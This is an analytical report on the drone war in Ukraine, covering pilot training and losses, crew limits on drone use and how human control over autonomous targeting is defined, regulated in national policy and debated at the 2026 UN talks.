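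Ukraine hunts Russian crews too. Euromaidan Press reported that in January 2026 Syrskyi ordered the army to form special units to find and destroy them. In October Ukraine's Third Army Corps was finishing Vivaldi, an operation against Rubicon itself. Its commander, Andrii Biletskyi, said that his corps had used drones without limit on every Rubicon position it found and that Rubicon's morale had fallen sharply, according to *Russia’s Rubicon hunts Ukrainian drone pilots* (Zoria, 2026). A general is a poor judge of the enemy's morale, but using that many drones makes sense because fifty $400 drones cost $20,000 and the enemy needs months to train another crew.

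### Crew losses

Neither army publishes its drone crew losses, and there seems to be no reliable outside count. Each side publishes its strikes on the other. Russia's Rubicon unit released footage of 31 strikes in January 2025, 1,016 in June and 2,246 in November, but these include drones shot down and equipment destroyed, and the unit chooses what to post. Ukraine claims to have hit about 4,200 Russian drone pilot positions in February 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia rushes to 101,000 drone troops by April* (2026), and about 10,000 in May, according to RBC-Ukraine.

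The Ukrainian figures cannot be a count of crews destroyed. If Russia had lost a crew of three to every hit in February, it would have lost 12,600 people that month. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, says that Russia's drone personnel grew from 86,000 at the start of the year to 114,000 on 1 May (razomua.media, *Russia Copies SBU Structure of AFU and Recruits Army of Drone Operators*). To grow by 7,000 a month while losing 12,600, Russia would have needed almost 20,000 new people a month, or about 235,000 a year. Its goal for 2026 is to train 70,000 drone specialists (DroneXL, 2026). Many of the hits must have damaged equipment, struck the same position again or landed on empty positions.

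Even moderate losses put a heavy load on training. Suppose Ukraine has 25,000 pilots and loses 5% of them each month, an invented rate, to death, injury, exhaustion or transfer. It would need 1,250 new pilots a month, and the average pilot would serve for 20 months. At 10%, it would need 2,500 a month, and the average pilot would serve for ten months. Higher losses therefore leave a less experienced force, even if the schools fill every vacancy.

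### Half a year to make a pilot

Sources give different training times because they start and stop counting at different points. New Ukrainian soldiers first do 51 days of basic training, according to *Teaching the humans in the loop* (Matlack and Gill, 2026). At one army flight school, Kyiv Post reports, the course takes 39 days for a Mavic, 40 to 45 for a Vampire bomber and close to two months for an FPV drone. A new pilot then flies under veteran supervision for about three months before flying most missions solo. For an FPV pilot, that adds up to about 200 days. The common figure of "at least three months" covers a shorter period, which the Typhoon member described as going from scratch to beginner level.

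Flight schools are easier to expand than supervised flying, which happens in crews that are also fighting. An instructor who teaches about ten students at a time in two-month courses can train about 60 a year, so 250 instructors could train the 15,000 new pilots a year that the 5% example requires. If 1,250 new pilots a month each flew under supervision for three months, about 3,750 trainees would be flying at any time, one for every seven crews.

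No good public total exists for the number of pilots Ukraine trains. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says that private and state instructor schools trained more than 5,000 drone operators in 2025. The drone maker SkyFall told Kyiv Post that its schools had trained more than 20,000 since 2023, including experienced pilots switching to a new drone. Matlack and Gill report that three large non-profit groups have trained over 250,000 people since 2022, in subjects ranging from flying to engineering and navigation. The same person can appear in all of these figures, so their sum would not be the number of new pilots.

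Pilots are not interchangeable either. Each of the army school's courses covers a single type of drone, and Ukraine uses at least 200 different uncrewed systems. Because drones become obsolete within months, much of what a pilot knows does too. According to Matlack and Gill, instructors at one centre have to practise with experienced operators two or three days a month to keep up.

Time limits the training of drone crews more than money does. One foreign manufacturer charges about €30,000 to train four reconnaissance pilots, or €7,500 each, roughly the price of 20 FPV drones.

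Russia is trying to solve the same problem with larger numbers. Syrskyi said that the Russian drone forces had 101,000 people in April and would have 165,500 by the end of the year (Balachuk, 2026, *Russia plans to increase its unmanned systems forces to 165,000 personnel*). Recruiters look for gamers, model aircraft enthusiasts and civilian drone pilots, according to the Jamestown Foundation, and 32 universities teach drone courses. Contracts run for at least a year, including two months of compulsory training. If a Russian pilot also needs three months under supervision, as a Ukrainian one does, a one-year contract leaves seven months of full service.

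The Kremlin's stated goal is a million drone specialists by 2030, according to DroneXL, while Matlack and Gill give a target of 1.5 million operators. In *Russian military launches recruitment drive for drone units* (2026), Long War Journal expected the new recruits to replace losses as well as fill new units. It also warned that sending so many of them to drone units could leave assault units short of soldiers.

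### What a good pilot is worth

In Matlack and Gill's interviews in Ukraine, a common estimate was that the pilot's skill accounts for up to 80% of a mission's success. Kirichenko (2025) reports in *Ukraine's drone war lesson for Europe* that Maria Berlinska, who heads a Ukrainian drone training project, credits up to 90% to the training of the whole team. Neither source gives a method for its figure, and people who provide training have a reason to rate it highly. It is also unclear what 80% of a success would mean, because a mission needs both a working drone and a competent pilot.

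Success rates are more useful. The Typhoon member said that the best pilots succeed on 70 to 80% of missions and those of middling skill on 40 to 50%. Front-line operators gave CSIS a much lower rate of 10 to 15% for most FPV missions. The Typhoon rates are probably higher because they are more recent and describe a strong unit. A crew that flies three missions a day hits an average of 2.25 targets at a 75% success rate and 0.45 at 15%, so an army that loses one of its best crews needs five ordinary ones to replace it.

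The ordinary crews also need about 6.7 drones for each hit, compared with 1.3 for the best. An army with plenty of drones can make up for lost skill by using more of them, but the extra flights require more crews.

### The ceiling on daily use

The number of drones an army can use depends on its crews as well as its factories:

drones used per day = crews × sorties per crew × drones flown at once

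Ten million drones a year, the output that Zelensky claimed in July, is about 27,400 a day. If each crew flies three sorties a day with one drone at a time, the army needs about 9,100 crews to fly them all. If each pilot runs five drones at once, it needs about 1,800. Both figures depend heavily on the assumed number of sorties.

| Assumption | Sorties per crew per day | Drones at once | Crews needed for 27,400 drones a day |
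|---|---|---|---|
| Steady work | 3 | 1 | 9,100 |
| Steady work, five drones per pilot | 3 | 5 | 1,800 |
| A busy day, every day | 24 | 1 | 1,100 |
| Ukraine's average in March 2026 | 0.44 | 1 | 62,000 |

The last row comes from UNITED24 Media, which cites Syrskyi as saying that Ukrainian drone units flew over 11,000 combat missions a day in March. With 25,000 crews, that is less than one mission per crew every two days. At that rate, 62,000 crews of three would need about 187,000 people, more than twice as many as now work in Ukrainian drone operations.

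The average is low partly because crews rest, move, and wait for better weather or targets. Some watch the front for hours with a single camera drone, and others stand by to intercept Shaheds. Drone shortages in some brigades may also lower the average, but they cannot fully explain it, since the army received over a million more FPV drones in 2025 than it flew. The rate has probably risen since March. If there were still 25,000 crews in October and they flew about 18,000 missions a day, judging by the number of hits, the army would need about 38,000 crews at that rate to use 27,400 drones a day.

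Rotation alone could explain much of the gap. Assuming a crew spends one day in three at its position, the army needs 27,400 crews to keep 9,100 at work. Those crews would take about 82,000 people, roughly everyone in Ukrainian drone operations today, leaving nobody for reconnaissance or air defence. To use ten million drones a year, Ukraine would probably need more crews, more flights per crew or more drones per pilot.

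### One pilot, five bombers

The best-documented case of one pilot controlling several combat drones is Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian bomber unit described in Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* (August 2026). A target can be 35 to 60 kilometres from the launch site, more than 25 minutes' flight each way, and the pilot has little to do on the way. Route-planning software now handles the journey for up to five bombers, and the pilot connects to each one for a few minutes to aim its strike.

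If lining up a strike takes five minutes (the article gives only "a few"), five strikes take 25 minutes of the pilot's time, and the flights last at least 50. One pilot can therefore comfortably handle five bombers if they arrive one after another. The gain is smaller with FPV drones, because their flights are shorter and the pilot steers for most of the way.

One-to-many control saves fewer people than the ratio of drones to pilots suggests. Five crews of three have 15 members. If one pilot flies all five bombers but each bomber still needs two people to load and maintain it, the total falls only to 11. A Russian strike on that pilot would also ground five bombers instead of one.

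Reconnaissance may be easier to automate. The Ukrainian company Sine Engineering makes modules that let a Mavic fly to an observation point, stay there for 30 to 40 minutes and return, while the operator only turns the camera. Its chief executive, Andrii Chulyk, says reconnaissance accounts for 70 to 80% of current demand for autonomy. An observation drone that flies itself does not choose what to attack, so it is not an autonomous weapon.

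Chulyk also estimates that a drone able to find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000, compared with about $700 for a piloted night FPV drone that can lock on to a target. The swarm drone would be an autonomous weapon if nobody chose its target. His company argues that one automated FPV drone can replace up to ten simpler ones on hard missions. If it replaced only three, the army would pay about $2,500 instead of $2,100 but save two flights. An army with idle crews should refuse that trade, but one with too few pilots should probably accept it. Terminal guidance also saves crews' time by raising the share of drones that reach their targets.

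Other developers are more cautious. The Fourth Law, which makes guidance modules, prefers to add target lock to cheap existing drones, and says this makes a radio-controlled drone two to four times more effective. Steckler reports that in January 2026 the company's chief executive called the state of swarming "overstated". Steckler adds that swarms, whose drones communicate and coordinate, remain immature, have their own weaknesses to jamming and still need at least one pilot to control them. Lasar's Group uses a much simpler method, in which one pilot can handle the bombers one at a time. Its success is therefore good evidence for one-to-many control but weak evidence for swarms.

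Automation can even require more people. Yevhen Lesin of Ukraine's 412th Nemesis brigade, which uses uncrewed systems, warned that launching interceptors automatically from ground robots creates technical problems and takes more staff. Outside Ukraine, the evidence comes mostly from demonstrations. Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations* reports that a single operator controlled several aircraft in an Israeli manufacturer's demonstration. The American company Shield AI told TWZ in May that one operator would direct a swarm of LUCAS drones in a test that autumn. Even a successful demonstration does not show how many people a unit needs after months under fire.

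### Robots in place of infantry

Ukraine is also using machines to make up for a shortage of infantry. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reports that front-line units often have 50 to 60% of the soldiers they should have, and some have 30%. Analysts put the army's overall shortfall at 300,000 people. In some sectors, at most 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 kilometres. Drones, minefields, sensors and artillery cover the gaps between positions.

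Ground robots completed over 12,000 missions in May 2026, up from 7,000 in January. The May total is nearly 400 a day, or about one for every three kilometres of front. ArmyInform reports that logistics and supply problems have kept units from using the robots as much as they want. Most missions are still supply runs and evacuations, so soldiers continue to occupy the positions.

Ground robots need operators too. Oleh Fedoryshyn of the robot maker DevDroid told Oboronka, a Ukrainian defence outlet, that unmarked, cratered dirt roads are much harder for an autopilot than a highway. His company's robots drive themselves only across short stretches without a signal, and then the operator takes over again. For now, using a robot to deliver food makes the job safer but still takes a soldier to operate it.

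Drone units and infantry compete for the same people. Ukraine's 80,000 drone personnel equal more than a quarter of its estimated troop shortfall. Moving them to the trenches would do more harm than good, since drones cause most Russian casualties. Some drone operators might not be in the army without drones, because Ukraine offers civilians contracts that guarantee service as a drone operator.

### The argument for human mass

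*Ghost in the Machine*, a 2025 essay in the Texas National Security Review, argues that Western governments put too much faith in uncrewed systems and too little in large numbers of soldiers. When evenly matched countries fight for survival, it argues, each escalates in response to the other until only large numbers of people can settle the war. On this view, machines will not make such a war cheap or controllable, and killing people will remain the aim because human suffering has the greatest effect on political will.

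Countries have cut their armies faster than robots have arrived to replace the soldiers. In 2017 a British intelligence analyst predicted that the US military would have more combat robots than human soldiers by 2025. In 2024 it still had 1.28 million people on active duty, though this was its smallest active force since 1940. The British Army had shrunk by 30% since 2000.

The war in Ukraine supports much of this argument. Both armies have millions of drones, and both are short of people. Ukraine also measures its success by the attrition of Russian soldiers. Zelensky wants to inflict 50,000 casualties a month, and Defence Minister Fedorov has set a benchmark of more than 200 for each square kilometre Russia takes, which he thinks would make further advance impossible.

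The war also shows a limit to the argument. With some brigades at half strength, Ukraine has held a larger army to an average advance of no more than a few kilometres a year. Livingstone attributes this partly to replacing infantry with machines. *Ghost in the Machine* objects to using drones to justify smaller armies, but it does not call them useless, and Ukraine did not choose to be short of soldiers.

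*The End of the Exposed Warfighter* (2026) argues nearly the opposite. It predicts that because people take so long to train and cost so much to replace, losses will push them out of exposed combat roles and into remote command and supervision, while cheap machines fight at the point of contact. This describes the spread of drones and supply robots well, but moving back from the trench has not made people safe, since Rubicon looks for operators up to 10 kilometres from the front.

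The two positions are partly compatible, because drones can change where soldiers serve without reducing how many an army needs. Drones have moved many soldiers out of the trenches, but the drone force has grown to about 80,000 people in Ukraine and over 100,000 in Russia. The Australian Army Research Centre rejects the idea that drones will completely replace people, partly because even the smartest ones depend on operators, technical specialists and someone to assign targets. Letting one operator control several drones could slow the force's growth if the practice spreads from bombers to FPV drones. Until then, if an army doubles its drone production without training more crews, most of the extra drones will sit in storage.

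## What human control of a drone consists of

One pilot can run several drones only if software makes some of the decisions that the pilot used to make. How much control is lost depends on which decisions the software makes. A commander gives up very little control by letting software fly a bomber to its target area, but much more by letting it choose what the bomber attacks. A manufacturer might call the drone autonomous in either case.

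### Six decisions

Every drone attack involves six decisions:

1. where to search, and for how long
2. what counts as a target, such as tanks only or any military vehicle
3. which particular target to attack
4. whether to approve the attack, given who or what is nearby
5. how to steer the drone to the target
6. whether to stop the attack before impact

The pilot of an ordinary FPV drone chooses a target, approves the attack and steers the drone, and can still turn it away, all within about a minute. Software can take over these tasks one at a time. The table shows who decides what in four systems.

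| Decision | Piloted FPV drone | FPV drone with terminal guidance | Supervised interceptor | Drone released to search alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where to search | Commander and crew | Commander and crew | Crew assigns a sector of sky | Commander sets an area |
| What counts as a target | Commander and crew | Commander and crew | Crew sets the type, software recognises it | Commander sets the type, software recognises it |
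| Which target | Pilot | Pilot | Software | Software |
| Approval | Pilot, until impact | Pilot, at lock-on | Crew, when it switches the system on | Commander, at launch, for every target |
| Steering | Pilot | Pilot, then software | Software | Software |
| Stopping | Pilot, until the last moment | Pilot, while the link lasts | Supervisor, if there is time | Nobody, once the link is gone |

The supervised interceptor in the table picks its own targets, so it is an autonomous weapon even though a person is watching. Most Ukrainian interceptors still depend on a pilot.

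Terminal guidance changes only the end of an attack, but bystanders can move in that time. If a pilot locks on from one kilometre away and the drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour, it arrives 36 seconds later, long enough for a person to walk about 50 metres towards the target. Guidance can also protect bystanders, because a jammed drone without it may come down anywhere.

A commander who releases a drone to search alone for an hour has approved a type of target in a certain area without seeing any of the targets. In that hour, a pedestrian could walk five kilometres, and a convoy could arrive and leave.

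Weapons like this have existed for decades. Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, circles over an area and dives on enemy radars. Its targets are easy for software to identify because it homes in on radar emissions, and civilians don't operate air defence radars. Targeting people is much harder. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that in August 2026 experts knew of no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons to target people directly. This is compatible with Kryzhanivska's report that some Russian drones can already find, select and strike targets with no operator, because an army can have a capability without using it. Use would also be difficult to confirm, since wreckage may show what the software could do but not whether the crew had switched that function on.

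How much judgment a drone needs depends on where it operates as well as on its software. Ramos (2026) argues in *We Shot the Wrong People* that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean or in structured airspace, where there is little to confuse them. In a ruined street, a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. By this argument, an interceptor over Ukraine needs far less judgment than a drone searching a village. But Ukrainian fighters and long-range drones fly in the same airspace as the Shaheds, so an interceptor that picks its own targets could still shoot down Ukrainian aircraft.

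Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in, so Ramos gave permission to fire. The shots hit the wrong position, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos uses the story to argue for keeping people in charge of lethal decisions, but human judgment failed here even with trained soldiers and several sources that agreed. The story better supports the view that human approval is only as reliable as the information behind it. Ramos accepts that software comparing the sensor feeds might have spotted the contradiction. The essay's stronger claim, that more data and computing power cannot give AI this kind of judgment, is a prediction, and AI has passed many limits that people expected to last.

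### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and diplomats usually describe human control with three phrases. A person is "in the loop" if the weapon attacks only targets that a person has chosen or approved. A person is "on the loop" if the weapon chooses and attacks targets while the person watches and can stop it. People are "out of the loop" if nobody can intervene once the weapon is active. The FPV pilot is in the loop, the interceptor's supervisor is on the loop, and the commander who released a drone to search without a link is out of the loop.

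No single label for human control fits an FPV drone with terminal guidance. The pilot is in the loop when choosing the target, after lock-on can only stop the attack, and has no control once jamming cuts the link, though the drone is still attacking the target the pilot chose.

The labels also don't describe how much a person decides. Suppose software shows an officer 50 suspected positions and the officer approves the list in ten minutes. The officer is in the loop for all 50 but spends an average of 12 seconds on each. A second officer spends an hour studying one square kilometre, makes sure that no civilians are left there, and releases a drone that may attack only tanks, only in that square, for the next 15 minutes. This officer is out of the loop but has thought much harder about the attack.

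The labels also do not show how long before impact a person decided to strike. An FPV pilot decides seconds before. A crew that programs a Shahed to hit a building 1,000 kilometres away decides about five and a half hours before, since the drone flies at 180 kilometres an hour. The basic Shahed is not an autonomous weapon, because a person chooses the building, but nobody checks who is inside when it arrives.

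Being on the loop means little without time to act. The time a supervisor has for each interception is roughly:

time per decision = distance / (closing speed × number of interceptions at once)

An interceptor flying at 300 kilometres an hour towards a Shahed five kilometres away that is approaching at 180 would meet it in about 38 seconds. If one supervisor watches ten such interceptions at once, each gets less than four seconds of attention. Against jet-powered drones flying at 650 kilometres an hour, each gets less than two. The distance and the interceptor's speed are hypothetical, but with so little time a supervisor could not judge each target and could at best stop the whole system.

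Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A manufacturer can therefore advertise a drone with terminal guidance as autonomous, and a government can deny that its supervised interceptors are autonomous. It is more useful to ask who makes each of the six decisions.

### What national rules require

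The laws of war apply to drones as to other weapons. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that binds both Russia and Ukraine, requires people who plan an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is military. They must also cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The treaty does not require that anyone be able to cancel an attack up to the moment of impact, and armies have long fired shells that nobody could recall. An army under heavy jamming can also argue that a further check was not feasible.

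The best-known national rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have deliberately set no fixed level and do not read the phrase as requiring a person in the loop. A commander who understands a weapon and decides when, where and against what to release it may have exercised enough judgment.

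The directive mainly controls autonomous weapons through review. Senior officials must approve such a weapon before development begins and again before units receive it. Supervised weapons that defend crewed bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt, so an interceptor could be fully autonomous by the Pentagon's definition and still skip the review. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for an urgent military need, which a long war would probably create.

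Under the 2012 edition, an uncrewed weapon that depended on an operator to choose its targets was also not allowed to choose new ones if it lost contact. A drone with terminal guidance could therefore finish its attack on the truck its pilot had picked but could not switch to another. Any army that uses terminal guidance could adopt this rule, which limits what the software may do but keeps the protection against jamming.

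In June 2026 President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September, to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline, and so whether the phrase about human judgment has changed. The memorandum asks for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". That sentence does not mention human judgment, although it also refers to a policy elsewhere in the memorandum.

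The same memorandum weakens outside checks on the military's use of AI. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, explain that it makes the military chain of command, rather than external regulators, accountable for the use of AI. It also requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. Congress may add its own rules, and a Senate panel has approved some, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

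Ukraine's position is less clear. The Ministry of Defence has a rule that a person verifies the target at the final stage of an attack, yet Ukraine reportedly has no formal policy on autonomous weapons. These can both be true because the rule covers only how crews carry out attacks, while a formal policy would define autonomous weapons, assign responsibility for reviewing them and set conditions for their use.

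The ministry's rule does not define "the final stage". If the phrase means the last seconds before impact, the rule would forbid terminal guidance whenever the link breaks, which is when crews need it. Ukrainian crews use terminal guidance widely, so the ministry probably means the moment of lock-on. Either way, the rule would forbid a drone that searches for and attacks targets on its own. It would also forbid an interceptor that picks its own targets, unless the ministry applies the rule only to targets on the ground.

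Russia argues that existing law is enough. In papers for the 2022 UN talks, it accepted that people should keep control of weapons but wanted each state to choose the method, such as limits on the types of target or on the area, duration or scale of use. These limits are sensible, but it is unknown whether any of them binds a Russian drone crew.

China's position is less strict than it sounds. In 2018 it told the UN talks that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Its paper that year described such weapons as having several features together, including that nobody can stop them once they start and that they learn and extend their abilities by themselves. Read literally, this description would not cover a drone that hunts soldiers on its own if somebody can recall it or if its software stays fixed. In 2022 China proposed separating unacceptable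 autonomous weapons from acceptable ones, and listed similar features for the unacceptable kind. It has published no rule as detailed as the American directive.

### Where the UN talks stand

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, an arms treaty with 128 member states that decide by consensus. In June 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, asked states to move from discussion to negotiating a new protocol at the treaty's review conference that November (ICRC, 2026). In August its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" by letting machines target people, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*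 (2026).

About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules on autonomous weapons, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The conference ended on 21 November with a promise to develop new rules within two years, but the agreement leaves open whether they will be binding, as Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries in favour of binding rules, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

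Delegates spent hours debating a few words. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that some countries objected to "negotiate", so the states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead. The conference president, Julien Thöni, said work over the next two years should settle which weapons the laws of war forbid and which weapons states can regulate. If drones evolve every three to six months, as the BCG consultant quoted by Euronews estimates, they will go through four to eight generations in that time.

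The delegates already have a draft, which covers systems that "identify, select and engage" targets without human intervention and asks for "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to ThePrint. "Context appropriate" is about as flexible as the American "appropriate levels", but the draft adds "control", which suggests more than a good decision at launch. Because the definition lists three verbs joined by "and", a system is probably outside the draft if software finds and identifies a truck and a person only presses a button to select it, however little time the person had.

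The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Three days after the talks ended, Spoljaric told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (ICRC, 2026). In its advocacy paper, the ICRC says it wants to ban only "the most unacceptable" autonomous weapons.

According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), the UN and the ICRC want to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and those that deliberately target people. For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC has since 2021 proposed limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of use, along with human supervision and the ability to switch the weapon off in time.

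Under these proposals, states could keep supervised interceptors, because they attack drones and their effects are fairly predictable. States would have to ban drones that search trenches for soldiers, but drones that search roads for military trucks would be legal within limits. Since every truck has a driver, an army could keep much of the effect of an anti-personnel weapon by naming the vehicle as the target. The ban on unpredictable weapons also needs a threshold, since no operator can fully predict what a searching drone will find.

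### How control loosens within the rules

An army that requires a person to approve every attack can follow that rule exactly for years while the approval comes to mean less and less.

Human approval of a drone's target can come earlier. A pilot who at first approves the target from 200 metres away may later lock on from two kilometres, and later still pick the target from a reconnaissance photograph taken before take-off. A person approves the target in each case, but the information behind that approval is older by the time the drone arrives.

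The target type can also broaden from "tanks" to "military vehicles" and then to "vehicles on this road", perhaps because the enemy has started to move soldiers in pickups. Civilians drive pickups too, and the officer who approves the broader type may never see the individual vehicles it puts at risk.

Commanders can enlarge the search area or extend the search, because a drone that comes back without finding anything looks like a waste. Instead of searching a square kilometre that a reconnaissance crew has watched all morning, the drone might then search an unobserved ten-kilometre strip. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to complete their attacks within the time and area that the commander intends, but the commander can choose a larger area.

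One person can also operate more drones. The pilot in Lasar's Group who runs five bombers still aims each strike, and so still approves it. But the pilot has less attention for each bomber and would have to rely more on the software if several arrived at the same time.

Finally, the operator can have less time to refuse. The biggest change is from a system that attacks only if the operator approves to one that attacks unless the operator refuses. An army can make this change with a software setting. The operator keeps the same screen and the same authority, but a distraction or a jammed link that would have prevented the attack now lets it go ahead.

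The chance of a wrongful attack under one human approval rises with the number of drones it covers and the area each drone searches. In an invented example, a road area has two vehicles per square kilometre and the software wrongly attacks a vehicle in 2% of cases. If one approval covers one drone searching one square kilometre, the software assesses two vehicles, and the chance of at least one mistake is 4%. If one approval instead covers five drones searching four square kilometres each, the software assesses 40 vehicles, and the chance rises to about 55%. This calculation treats mistakes as independent, but real ones may cluster, because software that confuses a farm truck with an army truck will probably do so every time.

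There can be good reasons for each change. Nobody can approve interceptions one by one when jet-powered drones arrive in large groups, and a larger search area may be safe in a zone that civilians left long ago. But people outside the army cannot easily see these changes. A wrecked drone does not show how long before impact somebody approved the attack or how many other drones that person was watching. Investigators would need the mission records and settings, which armies rarely hand over.

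## Does high attrition push militaries to relax human control?

Many writers on the war in Ukraine explain the loosening of human control by attrition. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Armies have more drones than their crews and radio links can use.
2. A drone that chooses its own targets needs neither a pilot nor a link.
3. An army fighting for its survival uses whatever works.
4. It will therefore let drones choose their own targets.

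Attrition gives an army a reason to change who picks the targets mainly when it loses pilots, because they take much longer to replace than drones. Losing drones alone gives it no such reason. Failed radio links can also push an army to relax human control, but they fail mostly because the enemy jams them, which would happen even if the army lost no pilots.

### More drones than crews can use

Ukraine's forces received over a million more FPV drones in 2025 than their crews flew. Kyrylo Budanov, head of President Zelensky's office, said in April 2026 that making more drones no longer solved the problem (Hollingworth, 2026, *Ukrainian official advocates for artificial intelligence, autonomous drones for battlefield deployment*). He thought both armies had reached the limit of existing control technology and needed drones that identify targets independently.

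The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* makes the fullest case that losses are pushing militaries to relax human control. It reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week. Ukraine struggles to replace the people it loses because wounded soldiers wait one to three days for evacuation, 200,000 troops are absent without leave, and two million men are evading mobilisation.

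That brigade's week was exceptional. A force that lost 70% of its operators every week would have fewer than 1% left after four weeks, yet Ukrainian crews flew more missions in April 2026 than in November 2025. Both countries are still training drone operators by the tens of thousands, which suggests that neither expects software to replace them soon.

Armies can also protect pilots by moving them out of the enemy's reach. In April, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said that pilots had shot down targets from hundreds and even thousands of kilometres away, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine first to scale remotely operated interceptor drones, defense minister says* (2026). A person still chooses the target, but the army depends more on its communication links. The Cipher Brief describes control from anywhere in the country as Ukraine's near-term goal and full autonomy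 as its ultimate one.

### What a self-targeting drone saves

A drone that picks its own targets reduces crew size by less than the argument implies, because two of the three crew members would still have to carry, load and launch it. But the crew could leave as soon as it launched the drone, without sending out radio signals that the enemy could trace.

Ground robots show that a military can respond to attrition by using machines to keep soldiers out of danger while people still make the decisions. Ukrainian robots completed over 30,000 missions in October, four times as many as in January (Farrell 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). That is one mission a day for every 1.2 kilometres of front. The Cipher Brief reports that armed robots held front-line positions for 45 days in late 2025 while operators controlled them from safe locations.

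The software also has to recognise targets well enough to be worth using. Steckler reports that the best recognition software that runs on small devices performs about 30% worse than the laboratory versions. Both armies try to fool it with inflatable and plywood decoys. A long war also leaves wrecks, which a drone may mistake for working vehicles.

Suppose a self-targeting drone costs $500 and reaches a vehicle 75% of the time, as a drone with terminal guidance does. If four out of five vehicles in the area are wrecks that the software cannot tell from working ones, the army spends $500 / (0.75 × 0.2), or about $3,300, per working vehicle hit. An ordinary pilot with a plain drone spends about $2,700. If better software sent only one strike in three at a wreck, the cost would fall to $1,000. The price and the share of wrecks are invented, but the example shows that the software's ability to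 recognize wrecks can matter more than the cost of the drone.

The cost of onboard computing is becoming a weaker objection to autonomous weapons. Kryzhanivska reports that some Russian systems run on a computer costing about $100, compared with $300 for a Ukrainian guidance module. Cheaper computers can usually run only simpler software, so using them may lead to more mistakes.

### What an army fighting for survival accepts

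Danylo Tsvok, who runs the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told AP in April 2026 that AI was "about our survival". But he said in the same interview that the aim was efficiency and "not about reaching 100% autonomy".

Fedorov went further in May, when he called autonomous weapons "the new nuclear weapons" and said that countries with them would be protected (The New York Times, quoted by razomua.media). His strategy caused conflict with the military command, and Zelensky dismissed him in July. Fedorov said his removal could slow the change but not stop it (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). He also said that Ukraine had used strikes on occupied Crimea to test a drone that chooses targets without a radio link, but had not mass-produced it.

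Officially, Ukraine is more cautious. The ministry requires a person to verify targets. Ukraine's 2025 submission to the UN lists fully autonomous weapons, loss of human control and faulty target identification among the risks of military AI. A government gives up little by making such statements, and Ukraine depends on allies who want to hear them. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that officials were talking to defence companies about relaxing the rules.

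Soldiers can want to keep a person in charge because they distrust the software. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, said in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* (March 2025) that every branch of the Ukrainian military she had spoken to distrusted the technology. She said recognition software had in some cases classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. An army fighting for survival has good reason to avoid a weapon that might attack its own side. But Bondar was describing the software of early 2025, and soldiers may trust newer versions more.

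The survival argument also fits Russia poorly. Russia's existence is not at stake, yet the best-documented self-targeting attacks of 2026 are Russian. Desperation may make an army relax human control faster, but armies can do so without being desperate.

### The test near Bakhmut

The most direct claim that drones have already hunted people on their own comes from one man, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, whom Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* describes as a game entrepreneur with a drone start-up. In June 2026 he told New Scientist about a 2024 test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine. He said ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions in "Terminator mode", searched an area and attacked whatever their software recognised as a target.

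Nobody watched the attacks, because the drones sent back no video. Ukrainian crews later flew piloted drones over the area and found, in Kokhanovskyy's words, "a couple of soldiers, one truck". He concluded that the ten drones had hit them. Artillery or another crew's drone could have hit them before the inspection, and the pictures could not show whether the soldiers had been fighting, wounded or trying to surrender when they were hit.

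If the drones hit two soldiers and a truck separately, three out of ten succeeded. That is at least twice the rate of most FPV missions in the CSIS study, but no better than a highly skilled pilot's. If the soldiers were in the truck, a single drone may have hit all of them. Either result falls well short of Kokhanovskyy's boast that "everything will be dead" after a launch.

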